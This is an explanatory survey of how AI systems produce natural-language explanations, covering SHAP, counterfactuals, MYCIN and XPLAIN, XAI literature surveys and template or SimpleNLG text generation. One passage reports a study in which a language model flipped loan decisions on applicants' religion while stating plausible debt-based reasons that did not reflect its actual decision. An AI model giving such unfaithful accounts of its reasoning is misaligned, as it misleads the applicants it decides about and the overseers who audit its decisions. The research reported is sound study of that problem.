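# Natural-Language Explanations from AI Systems: How They Are Produced and Where They Fall Short

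## What is a natural-language explanation of an AI decision?

A natural-language explanation is a text in a human language that gives reasons for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a letter telling a loan applicant why the bank's software rejected the application. Producing these texts is part of explainable AI (XAI), the research on making AI decisions understandable to people. That research began in the 1970s, when programs applied rules that experts had written by hand. *Asking Why in AI* attributes its recent revival to machine learning, especially deep learning, in which a system fits millions of numbers to data and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading those numbers.

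Lenders have legal reasons to care about how AI decisions are explained. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that two US credit statutes set rules for notifying applicants and giving them reasons for certain credit decisions. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and Article 86 gives a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in a decision.

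### One refusal, three explanations

A real case shows how much the form of an explanation matters. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van Den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany to train a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The forest estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk. For one applicant it estimated 70%, above the 25% threshold the researchers had set for refusal.

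They then applied SHAP, the most widely used method of feature attribution. SHAP gives each input feature a number for how far it moved the estimate up or down, averaged over all possible combinations of features. Drawn as a bar chart, the three largest numbers would show the applicant a bar towards refusal for the length of the loan, a smaller one in the same direction for the checking-account balance, and one towards approval for credit history. So the applicant gets a ranking and a direction. What the applicant doesn't get is a cut-off, or a unit that means anything outside data science. Van Den Bulck and colleagues remark that nobody can expect a loan applicant to interpret a value like +0.135. (It is one feature's share of the gap between this applicant's estimate and the model's average estimate, here 13.5 percentage points.)

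A lender whose software worked by rules might offer something else. This one is invented for illustration:

> IF the loan runs for more than 36 months AND the checking account holds less than 200 marks, THEN refuse.

The applicant now has two conditions with exact cut-offs, can check both against a bank statement, and knows that this rule applies only if both hold. But the rule doesn't show which condition matters more, or whether another rule would have flagged a 30-month loan. For a random forest, a rule this short could only be an approximation.

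For the third form, the researchers gave the SHAP values to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text), and had it write a letter. In the letter, the applicant reads that 48 months is "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants", that the low balance was the second most important factor, and that credit history helped. The letter is easy to follow, but some of its content is not in the chart. The researchers supplied the 18-month average separately, and the language model added the word "dramatically". An applicant could also easily conclude that an 18-month loan would have been approved, which SHAP values do not establish.

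### Local or global, built in or added afterwards

The chart, the rule and the letter all explain one refusal, so they are local explanations. A global explanation describes how the model works for any input, as a printout of a lender's complete rule book would. Most research on explaining systems that process language concerns local explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) found them in 46 of the 50 papers it reviewed.

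The same survey separates explanations that come from the prediction process itself (self-explaining) from those that need extra work after the prediction (post-hoc). A decision tree is self-explaining because the path an application takes through the tree is the reason for the result. SHAP and LIME are post-hoc. LIME feeds a model slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results.

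Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should drop post-hoc explanation and build models that people can interpret directly. That seems a reasonable default for credit decisions, but the claim that a model is interpretable also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that indicate how heavily it draws on each word. Researchers had treated these as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

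An explanation can be put into words whether the model is a black box or interpretable from the start. In *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), the language model GPT-4 puts explanations of loan decisions into words for one model of each kind.

### Explaining a decision and defending it

Researchers distinguish explanation from justification, though everyday usage treats them as the same. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on an earlier survey to define a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system made it. For example, if long loans go unpaid more often, a loan's length is a sound reason to refuse it, and a bank could cite that reason as a justification even if its model never used the length. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) records a similar split between "introspective" systems, whose explanations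 reflect the internal decision process, and justification systems, which output evidence supporting the decision.

In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used domain knowledge to produce justifications for people with no training in machine learning, and found that these helped people decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate. But a justification can harm an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. If it gives a good reason that played no part in the decision, the applicant may argue against that reason and leave the actual reason unchallenged.

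An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the system actually reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. For example, "We refused your application because your debts are too high for your income" sounds plausible because it resembles a typical refusal letter.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one version, writing that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. A single flipped pair could be chance, because the researchers collected one response per version. Over 2,500 applications, however,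 the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The explanation about debt is therefore plausible but, for at least some applicants, unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that in credit decisions, fluency makes a groundless rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

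Asking readers whether an explanation is good therefore measures its plausibility, since readers who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) accordingly treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness, and regards measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

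Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it departs from the model. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of case.

### "Why P rather than Q?" and "What would have to differ?"

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and considers this one of their most important findings for explainable AI (XAI). A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is the alternative the person had in mind (the foil).

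The obvious foil for the refused applicant is approval, but the applicant might instead ask, "Why did the bank refuse me and approve my brother?" If the brother also asked for 48 months, the length of the loan can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both of them. If the applicant asks, "Why did the bank refuse me this year, when it said yes last year?", the answer is whatever has changed since. The same refusal by the same model can therefore need several different explanations, and a letter written for the wrong foil will be accurate but won't help the applicant.

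Contrast also makes explanations shorter. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a beetle, and someone asks why it did not choose spider. "It has six legs" is a complete answer, even though having six legs is not enough to make something a beetle. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think all why-questions involve a contrast. In their view, some people simply want to know how a fact came about, and they need an unbroken causal chain rather than a comparison with an alternative.

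A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, if a model *f* returns the score *p* for the applicant's data *x*, the explanation gives different data *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) = *p′*, the score the applicant wanted. Every variable the explanation does not mention is held constant, and *x′* is ideally as close to *x* as possible.

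Miller warns against confusing a foil, which is a different outcome, with the counterfactual that matters for causes, which is a different starting point. One sentence can still combine both. "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" describes a different starting point and also answers "why refusal rather than approval?"

Counterfactuals are attractive because they describe how the output depends on facts outside the model, without making any claim about its inner workings. Anyone with access to the model can therefore check one by running the altered application. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argued that none of these aims requires looking inside the model.

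It is unclear what makes a counterfactual "close", for example whether £15,000 of extra income is further away than a year off the loan. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and suggest offering several counterfactuals. Some will involve more than one change. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), an applicant is told that raising income from $30,000 to $35,000 and the account balance from $200 to $400 would together have won approval. Rudin objects that any such change is sufficient but not necessary, and that the explanation should report the change the applicant would find easiest. The bank doesn't know which change that is, since some applicants would find it easier to get a better-paid job than to reduce their debt by $5,000, and others would find it harder.

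### From model to text in three steps

*Some Insights Towards a Unified Semantic Representation of Explanation* (Baaj, Poli and Ouerdane, 2019) divides the production of a textual explanation into three successive steps.

1. **Justification extraction** selects the facts that the explanation will state. It starts from the model together with all its internal values for the given input, such as the weights of a neural network or the record of which rules an expert system applied. ("Justification" here simply means the reasons offered, whether or not they match the process.)
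2. The **explanation format** is the data structure that holds those facts before they become text.
3. **Text generation** turns the contents of that structure into sentences.

Only the extraction step has to be designed for a specific type of model, so the other steps can be used with any system. Separating the steps also lets evaluators check an explanation's content before they consider its wording. Baaj and colleagues focused most on the middle step because they argued that the formats then in use, which were built around words and grammar, could not represent the justifications that modern systems give.

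In the German loan case, the extraction step computed SHAP values for the 17 features the model used and kept the top three. The formatting step put those features in a ranked list with their SHAP values, alongside a profile of the applicant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then generated the text.

An error can enter at each step. During extraction, a surrogate like those LIME builds may imitate a model's outputs through a completely different mechanism, as Danilevsky and colleagues caution. The format can also lose information that was extracted correctly. For example, if a long loan counts against people only when their balance is also low, a list with one number per feature can't show that the effect of loan length depends on balance.

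Text generation introduces its own errors, which Van Den Bulck and colleagues measured. According to the SHAP values, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, never described this and two similar features correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94% of the time. The researchers call such mistakes "plausible falsehoods". Their scores compare the text with the SHAP values, not with the random forest itself, so a letter could get a perfect score and still repeat errors made during extraction.

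Explanatory text comes from four sources:

- Rule traces are the oldest, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe how the first explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s put their internal goals and strategies into words.
- Verbalised model outputs are numbers or other technical results, such as SHAP values, that a program or a language model converts into sentences.
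- Text learned from human examples comes from a neural network trained on explanations that people wrote, which makes it likely to be plausible but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, gives no guarantee of faithfulness.
- Self-explanations are the reasons a language model writes for its own answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible reasons over faithful ones.

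When an explanation is written from a rule trace or a set of SHAP values, an auditor can compare the text with those extracted facts and see where they differ. A language model that explains its own answer usually writes the explanation directly from the question, leaving no intermediate record to compare.

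## How much of explainable-AI research deals with explanations in words?

Explanations in words make up a small part of explainable-AI research, judging by surveys of work published up to 2021. Researchers mostly present explanations as scores, charts and highlighted text. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, the AI systems that could explain themselves did so by printing English sentences, and researchers spent years working out why those sentences so often failed to explain.

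### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

The early systems were expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human experts. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certain) that it is the bacterium *Neisseria*.

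In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN translated its rules into English. Every rule combined a few functions from a library of 60, and each function had an English template with blanks. The program could therefore translate any rule, even a new one, without anyone writing an explanation for it.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions. Each condition could become a new goal, which MYCIN pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. A "history tree" recorded, for each goal, which rules MYCIN had tried, whether they succeeded, and why any failed.

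The doctor could move around this tree with two commands. WHY went up from a question to the goal it served, and HOW went down from a conclusion to its grounds. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It listed three conditions it had already established (the stain, the rod shape and the organism's use of oxygen) and the one still open. A second WHY produced the next goal up, the organism's identity. When the doctor asked HOW it had established the use of oxygen, MYCIN cited another rule. When asked the same about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

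MYCIN could also answer some questions about why it had not reached a particular decision. It found the rules that would have led to that decision and reported what had prevented them from applying.

These answers were faithful because they came from a record of the rules the program had run. Few later systems can explain their output as faithfully.

### Why reading out the rules was not enough

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports that MYCIN's explanations were surprisingly little help when a program called GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. For example, one rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason because MYCIN didn't need it to apply the rule. A student who has only the rule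 can't judge when an exception might be worth making.

The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why the program checked for alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. Other choices of order had a purpose. Whoever wrote Rule 543 had a reason for putting "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but the program did not record it.

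Clancey proposed storing the missing knowledge in three forms. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider first. Structure is the classification of diseases and risk factors that lets a general plan apply to a particular case. Support consists of the facts that justify a rule. For the steroids rule, the support is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

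Experts may not have the reasons for a rule in mind when they use it. Clancey found that doctors often could not say why their own rules were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously followed. Clancey (1993) later called these accounts "post-hoc design rationales" in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. They help someone interpret why a rule was written, but they don't prove that it is correct.

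In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found a similar gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the explanation described setting the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". It didn't plainly state that the program was going to lower the dose, and most of the text was about bookkeeping that would puzzle a doctor.

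Translating code has one advantage over the simpler method of storing ready-made sentences ("canned text"). The translation always matches the code, but a programmer can change the code and forget to update a stored sentence.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the digitalis program and ask questions aloud. Three kinds of question kept coming up in these informal trials. Some were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target level. Others asked for a justification. One person wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and the answer was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The rest were about the meaning of the program's own questions, such as whether kidney function is "stable" if it is abnormal but steady.

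Translating a program's code into words can explain only its method. Swartout compares an expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the medical reasons but didn't need to include them for the program to work.

### Storing knowledge for the explanation

Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the digitalis adviser and keep a record of how it did so. This program, the Writer, started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller and smaller goals until it reached basic operations such as addition. It drew on two separate stores of knowledge:

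- The **domain model** held textbook facts. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.
- The **domain principles** held methods. One of them was that if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects, the dose should be lower.

The Writer compared this principle with the domain model, found two matching conditions, high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step to reduce the dose for each. It also saved the match. XPLAIN, the complete system, could then tell a doctor that it was asking for the potassium level because low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's pacing, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor next asked why it needed the calcium level, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the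 similarity to potassium.

An answer like this is a justification, but it is better grounded than most because its medical reasons are the ones the Writer used to produce the code. XPLAIN did not handle the questions about meaning.

In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore turned the idea into a general framework, the Explainable Expert System (EES). The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates it with a program that suggests improvements to code written in the language LISP. An ordinary expert system would contain only the rule "replace setq with setf" (two commands for storing a value). EES derived that advice from the more general knowledge that setf works with a wider range of variables and that a more general command makes a program easier to maintain. Paris admits that some programmers would dispute this, and argues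 that seeing the reasoning is then especially important for them. EES also aimed to support dialogue. Earlier systems could present an explanation in only one way, so a user who didn't understand it couldn't get a different one.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it. Their approach, REX (for "reconstructive explainer"), leaves the expert system unchanged and produces the explanation separately, after the system has reached a conclusion. REX uses additional knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. The chain may be much easier to follow than the trace, but it isn't guaranteed to match how the expert system reasoned. The same trade-off between clarity and faithfulness arises with language models.

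By 1998, developers had shown little enthusiasm for EES. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues attributed this to the extra work of writing out abstract knowledge that the program didn't need in order to do its job. Barzilay and colleagues objected to REX because it repeated much of the reasoning the expert system had already done. They also mentioned a popular 1994 textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but never returns to it in the remaining 600 pages.

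Their own proposal divides the knowledge by what it is for and who has to write it. The names are easy to confuse:

| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning domain knowledge | The rules and facts the program needs to reach an answer | An expert in the subject |
| Communication domain knowledge | The concepts and relations people use when they talk about the subject | A "communication engineer" |
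| Domain communication knowledge | How to explain things in that field, including how to describe them | A "communication engineer" |

Barzilay and colleagues tried this on the Security Assistant, a program that recommends defences for computer systems. In its reasoning rules, the relation "prevents" connects five things: a defence, its location, the damage, where the defence prevents that damage, and any other damage that would cancel the defence. People don't talk like that, so the communication knowledge connects only a defence and the damage it prevents. As the program reasons, extra rules fill in a graph of these simpler relations. The system could use the same graph to produce either a short recommendation with links to follow-up questions or a full paragraph for a printed report.

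The drawback of this design is that the graph does not follow the program's reasoning. The Security Assistant could answer "Why are you recommending this?" but not "Why are you asking?", which MYCIN had handled with a single command.

### Seventy papers, 2006 to 2021

By the 2010s, most research on explanation concerned models that learn from data and have no rules to read out. Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, examined how ready the field was to provide explanations in words. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2006 to 2021, combining terms for explainable AI with terms such as "natural language generation", "verbalization" and "text". They kept journal papers only if the journal was in the top half of its field in the SCImago ranking, and conference papers only if three separate rankings graded the conference A or B.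 This left 70 papers.

They describe an explanation system as three layers, each of which passes its result to the next:

- **Context** covers what the explanation is about (a whole model, a single outcome or the model's internal mechanism) and who it is for.
- **Explanation generation** covers the method that produces the explanation, such as a decision tree, and the form of the result. That form might be a list of feature scores, the effect of changing an input, or a direct answer to a question.
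- **Message generation** turns this raw result into something a person can use: a chart, an image, a rule, a text or a dialogue.

Cambria and colleagues conclude that only a handful of recent works considered natural-language explanations for end users or implemented a method for generating them. Most systems that produced text did so by filling in templates. Most studies didn't specify an audience, which nearly always meant that their explanations suited technical users.

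The "handful" is hard to interpret because the same survey describes all 70 papers as using natural language. Presumably many of them mention language, or work with text, without producing explanations for an ordinary reader. The survey's main table maps 17 papers in detail, and only two of those use a dialogue system. These figures can't show what share of explainable-AI research as a whole deals with explanations in words, because the search included only papers that matched a language term.

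A 2020 survey by Danilevsky and colleagues comes closer to giving a share, though only for systems that process language. It covered 50 papers from the field's main conferences over seven years. In 33 of them, the explanation was a saliency display, such as a text with the important words highlighted. At most six used natural language. Some of the others could easily have done so, since they produced rules or programs, and Danilevsky and colleagues call turning these into sentences a "minor extension". There was also little evidence about which format worked best, because 32 of the 50 papers had no evaluation or only an informal one.

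### What one conversation would require

To show what was missing, Cambria and colleagues invented a conversation about software that sorts online job adverts into occupations. The software has labelled an advert "Data engineer", and a user wants to know why. Cambria and colleagues list what a system would need for the conversation as a whole. Matched to the individual answers, the requirements look like this:

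| What the user wants to know | The system's answer | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why "Data engineer", and which word mattered most? | "Data" and "architect", above all "architect" | Access to the model, to measure the effect of each word |
| Which word did not count? | "Senior" | Access to the model and to the steps that prepare the text |
| What would happen with "Senior Python data architect"? | The label would be "Data Scientist" | The ability to run the model on a new input |
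| Why not "Software engineer"? | No training example with "architect" had that label | Access to the training data |
| Why ignore "senior"? | It is too general | Access to the processing steps |
| What does "too general" mean, for a data scientist? | Its TF-IDF score is far from those of the other words | The training data and the user's background |
| And for the system's developer? | "Senior" is on the stopword list | The processing steps and the user's background |
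| Nothing (the system volunteers this) | "Experienced" is similar to "senior" but is not on the list | The processing steps, a measure of similarity between words, and a check that runs unprompted |

(TF-IDF scores a word highly if it is common in one document and rare in the others. A stopword list contains words that the software deletes before it classifies anything.)

Cambria and colleagues knew of no academic or commercial system that could do all of this. MYCIN could do a fair amount of it in the 1970s because its rules, facts and history were all in one program. In a machine-learning system, the model, the training data and the processing code are separate, and an explainer with access only to the model can't answer half of these questions, even if a fluent language model conducts the conversation.

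The developer is told that "senior" is on the stopword list. If so, the word had no effect because the software deleted it before the model saw it. The data scientist is told about the TF-IDF score, which explains why deleting the word might be sensible. The score is the cause only if someone used such scores to draw up the list, which is unclear from the conversation, so the data scientist may be getting a justification rather than the cause. Adapting an explanation to the listener is reasonable, but here it may change the reason as well as the vocabulary.

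### What later surveys cover and leave out

The Cambria survey is a good guide to its period but not to current research, because its papers end in 2021 and ChatGPT, the first widely used chat-based language model, appeared in November 2022. Its filter by venue ranking may also have missed early work, since rankings usually ignore workshops, where new topics tend to appear first. Baaj and colleagues, for example, presented their 2019 argument about explanation formats at a workshop.

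*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) is mainly about explanations in words. It surveys research that uses language models to make AI systems explainable, and it distinguishes three approaches: explaining a model's output after the fact, designing models that are interpretable from the start, and writing narratives for the people affected. For example, a doctor might read that a patient with normal blood pressure is still at risk because of high cholesterol and family history.

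The survey is less careful about faithfulness. It counts chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes on the way to an answer, as a form of built-in interpretability. But the experiment with loan applicants' religion showed that this reasoning needs testing, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Bilal and colleagues also present attention weights as built-in explanations, though earlier studies had cast doubt on them. They recommend judging the reliability of such explanations by checking that the facts are accurate and the logic is sound, but an explanation could pass both checks and still be unfaithful.

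Even in law, where courts have to give reasons, explanations in words do not dominate the research. *Explainable NLLP*, a survey published by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues in February 2026, collected 40 papers on explaining models that process legal text. About half of the papers rely on feature importance, and the explanations mostly work at the level of single words, for example by highlighting them. Only ten papers discuss the ethical implications of using AI in law, and five of those address the ethics of the explanations themselves.

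Resck and colleagues have no category for explanations in natural language. They took their list of techniques from Danilevsky and colleagues, who classified techniques separately from how explanations are presented, but they left out the presentation categories. One of the papers they cover generates "court views", the passages in which a court gives its reasons for a charge. They remark that these resemble natural-language explanations, but they classify the paper under feature importance and rule induction.

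Two surveys can't represent all the research published since 2021, and neither can establish what share of it now deals with explanations in words. Bilal and colleagues chose a topic in which nearly everything involves language, and Resck and colleagues grouped their papers in a way that doesn't show how many deal with such explanations. The share has very likely risen with the growth of language models, though this is an inference rather than a count.

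All four surveys also omit the explanation format, the middle step in Baaj and colleagues' account. They sort papers by technique, audience, task or type of display. Cambria and colleagues come closest to covering it because they include a heading for the general form of an explanation, but they describe what reaches the message layer as raw output, often in a notation specific to one model. Barzilay and colleagues had already designed a structure for that point in the process in 1998.

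## How does a program turn a model's output into sentences?

Before language models could do the writing, researchers put a model's output into sentences using methods borrowed from programs that write weather forecasts and summarize hospital data. These methods split the writing into small decisions, so researchers can trace a fact from the model to the finished text and see where it changes.

In a hypothetical case, a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 60% risk of failing to repay, and the lender refuses the loan. The average estimate across applicants is 40%, so the explanation has to account for the 20-point difference.

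### Dividing the estimate among the features

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of that difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all build an explanation of the same form:

*g*(*z′*) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ*z′*ᵢ

Here φ₀ is a starting value, φᵢ is the amount credited to feature *i*, and *z′*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. For the applicant's actual data every feature is present, so every *z′*ᵢ is 1. If the explanation matches the model's output *f*(*x*) for this applicant, the formula becomes:

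*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

| Part of the sum | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value (φ₀) | 0.40 |
| Missed payments | +0.25 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| Short account history | +0.05 |
| Model's estimate, *f*(*x*) | 0.60 |

In SHAP, the starting value is the model's expected prediction when nothing is known about the applicant. SHAP then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected prediction. The change can depend on the order. Suppose the short account history adds 0.02 if it comes before the missed payments but 0.08 if it comes after them, because the model treats the two together as a worse sign. Three features can come in six orders, and the history comes before the missed payments in half of them. SHAP averages over all six and gives the history 0.05, the same number it would give a feature that added 0.05 in every order.

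Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over possible values of the missing features. A common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent. That assumption is doubtful for features such as income and missed payments, since people with low incomes may well miss more payments.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers in this additive form meets three requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that feature's number must not fall. LIME sets its weights by rules of thumb and can break the first or third requirement. A program can therefore safely write "Together, these factors account for the 20-point difference" from exact SHAP values, but the sentence may be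 false if the numbers come from LIME.

### From numbers to a plan for the text

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes six tasks that text-generation systems have traditionally carried out. Even an explanation as short as this one involves all six.

The program first chooses which facts to include. It might leave out the account history because a 5-point effect hardly matters, or include it because the applicant has a right to know. It then turns the chosen facts into "messages", which are small records of meaning, such as *raises(missed payments, estimate, 0.25)*. In many systems, the messages are logical expressions, database entries or graphs.

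Next, the program orders the messages. It could start with the largest contribution, or give everything that counted against the applicant before what helped. It can also record relations between messages, for instance that the income contrasts with the other two features. The result is a text plan.

The program then groups messages into sentences. Gatt and Krahmer illustrate this with the footballer Sadio Mané, who scored three goals for Southampton in one match. Three sentences that each give the time of one goal are tedious to read, so the program can instead report in one sentence that Mané scored three times in under three minutes. In the loan explanation, it could put the two features that raised the estimate in one sentence.

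Choosing words is difficult because some of them imply a judgement. "Raised", "increased" and "pushed up" are interchangeable here, but "sharply raised" implies that the change was large, by a standard that depends on what is being described. A program that writes "sharply" therefore needs a rule for when 25 points is a lot. It also has to decide how to refer to things, for example when "the estimate" can become "it", which Gatt and Krahmer count as a separate task.

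In the last task, realisation, the program produces a grammatical sentence. It puts the words in order, chooses the verb forms, makes the subject and verb agree, and adds punctuation and small words such as "has" or "by".

The early tasks depend heavily on the subject, since what matters in a football report doesn't matter in a loan decision. The later ones are mostly about language, so developers can reuse the same software in very different applications. Someone building an explanation system can therefore download a program for the last task but usually has to write code for the first ones from scratch.

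### Filling in a template

The simplest way to produce the sentences is to fill in templates, as MYCIN did. A template for the loan explanation might look like this:

> The model estimates your risk of not repaying at [total]%. The average is [baseline]%. [Feature] [raised/lowered] the estimate by [size] points.

The program repeats the last sentence for each feature, starting with the largest, and picks "raised" for a positive number and "lowered" for a negative one:

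> The model estimates your risk of not repaying at 60%. The average is 40%. Missed payments raised the estimate by 25 points. Income lowered the estimate by 10 points. A short account history raised the estimate by 5 points.

Every figure is correct and easy to trace, but the text is monotonous. A developer could add a template that combines features ("Missed payments and a short account history raised the estimate by 25 and 5 points"). This template would need variants for one feature, for three features, and for applicants with nothing in their favour.

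Grammar adds further cases. The past tense avoids one of them, because "raised" can follow both "missed payments" and "income", but in the present tense the template would have to choose between "raise" and "raises". Templates are harder to write in some other languages. In Galician, the words for "of" and "the" merge into *do*, *da*, *dos* or *das*, depending on the gender and number of the noun, so the text before a blank depends on the noun that fills it. *Adapting SimpleNLG to Galician language* (Cascallar-Fuentes, Ramos-Soto and Bugarín, 2018) describes a weather service that handles this by combining templates with a surface realiser, software that turns a grammatical specification into a correct sentence.

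### Writing a grammatical specification

The realiser they adapted is SimpleNLG, a free software library originally written for English. In *SimpleNLG*, Gatt and Reiter (2009) divide realisation into two jobs. The first is to choose a grammatical form for a given meaning, such as whether to use a statement or a question, and which verb to use. The second is to carry out those choices by inflecting the words and putting them in order. SimpleNLG does only the second job, so the developer must make the choices.

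This was deliberate. Many larger realisers make the choices themselves, but they accept only input written in their own formalism, which limits the meanings they can handle. They can also slow down as they cover more of the language, and they are hard to adapt to specialised styles, such as the style of weather reports.

A program that uses SimpleNLG creates phrases from words, sets their grammatical features, and combines them into a sentence. A component called the lineariser then inflects the words and puts them in order. To produce "the boys left the house", Gatt and Reiter start with the verb "leave", set its tense to past, add an object made of "the" and "house", and supply "the boys" as the subject. Setting one more feature turns the sentence into a question.

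In that example, SimpleNLG copies the subject into the sentence unchanged because it is a fixed string, but can inflect the object because it is a phrase. Developers can mix the two. A bank could insert a phrase its lawyers have approved and let the software build the rest of the sentence.

The library handles word forms and sentence structure in separate components, so a developer who only needs to turn "payment" into "payments" can use the first without the second. It can draw its vocabulary from a US National Institutes of Health database of more than 300,000 entries covering medical and general English. If a specification is incomplete, the library normally produces an awkward but understandable sentence instead of crashing. In a test on 26 summaries averaging about 160 words, it took about a second per summary on an ordinary computer of the time.

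For the most important sentence of the loan explanation, a specification in this style would contain the following:

```
subject:   noun phrase
             determiner "the", adjective "missed", noun "payment"
             number: plural
verb:      "raise"
             tense: past    perfect: no    passive: no
object:    noun phrase
             determiner "the", adjective "estimated", noun "risk"
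             number: singular
modifier:  fixed string "by 25 percentage points"
```

From this specification, the software would produce "The missed payments raised the estimated risk by 25 percentage points." A second specification, with "income" as the subject and "lower" as the verb, would produce the sentence about income. If the developer changes the tense to present, "raised" becomes "raise", or "raises" if the subject is singular. The developer doesn't have to write a separate template for each form.

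### What the specification leaves out

Gatt and Reiter list the features that a specification can hold. A phrase can have a grammatical function (such as subject or object), a number, a tense, a clause form, a question type, and yes-or-no settings for perfect, passive and possessive. Features for individual words include where an adjective goes and whether a noun is countable. The list does not include cause, evidence or contrast.

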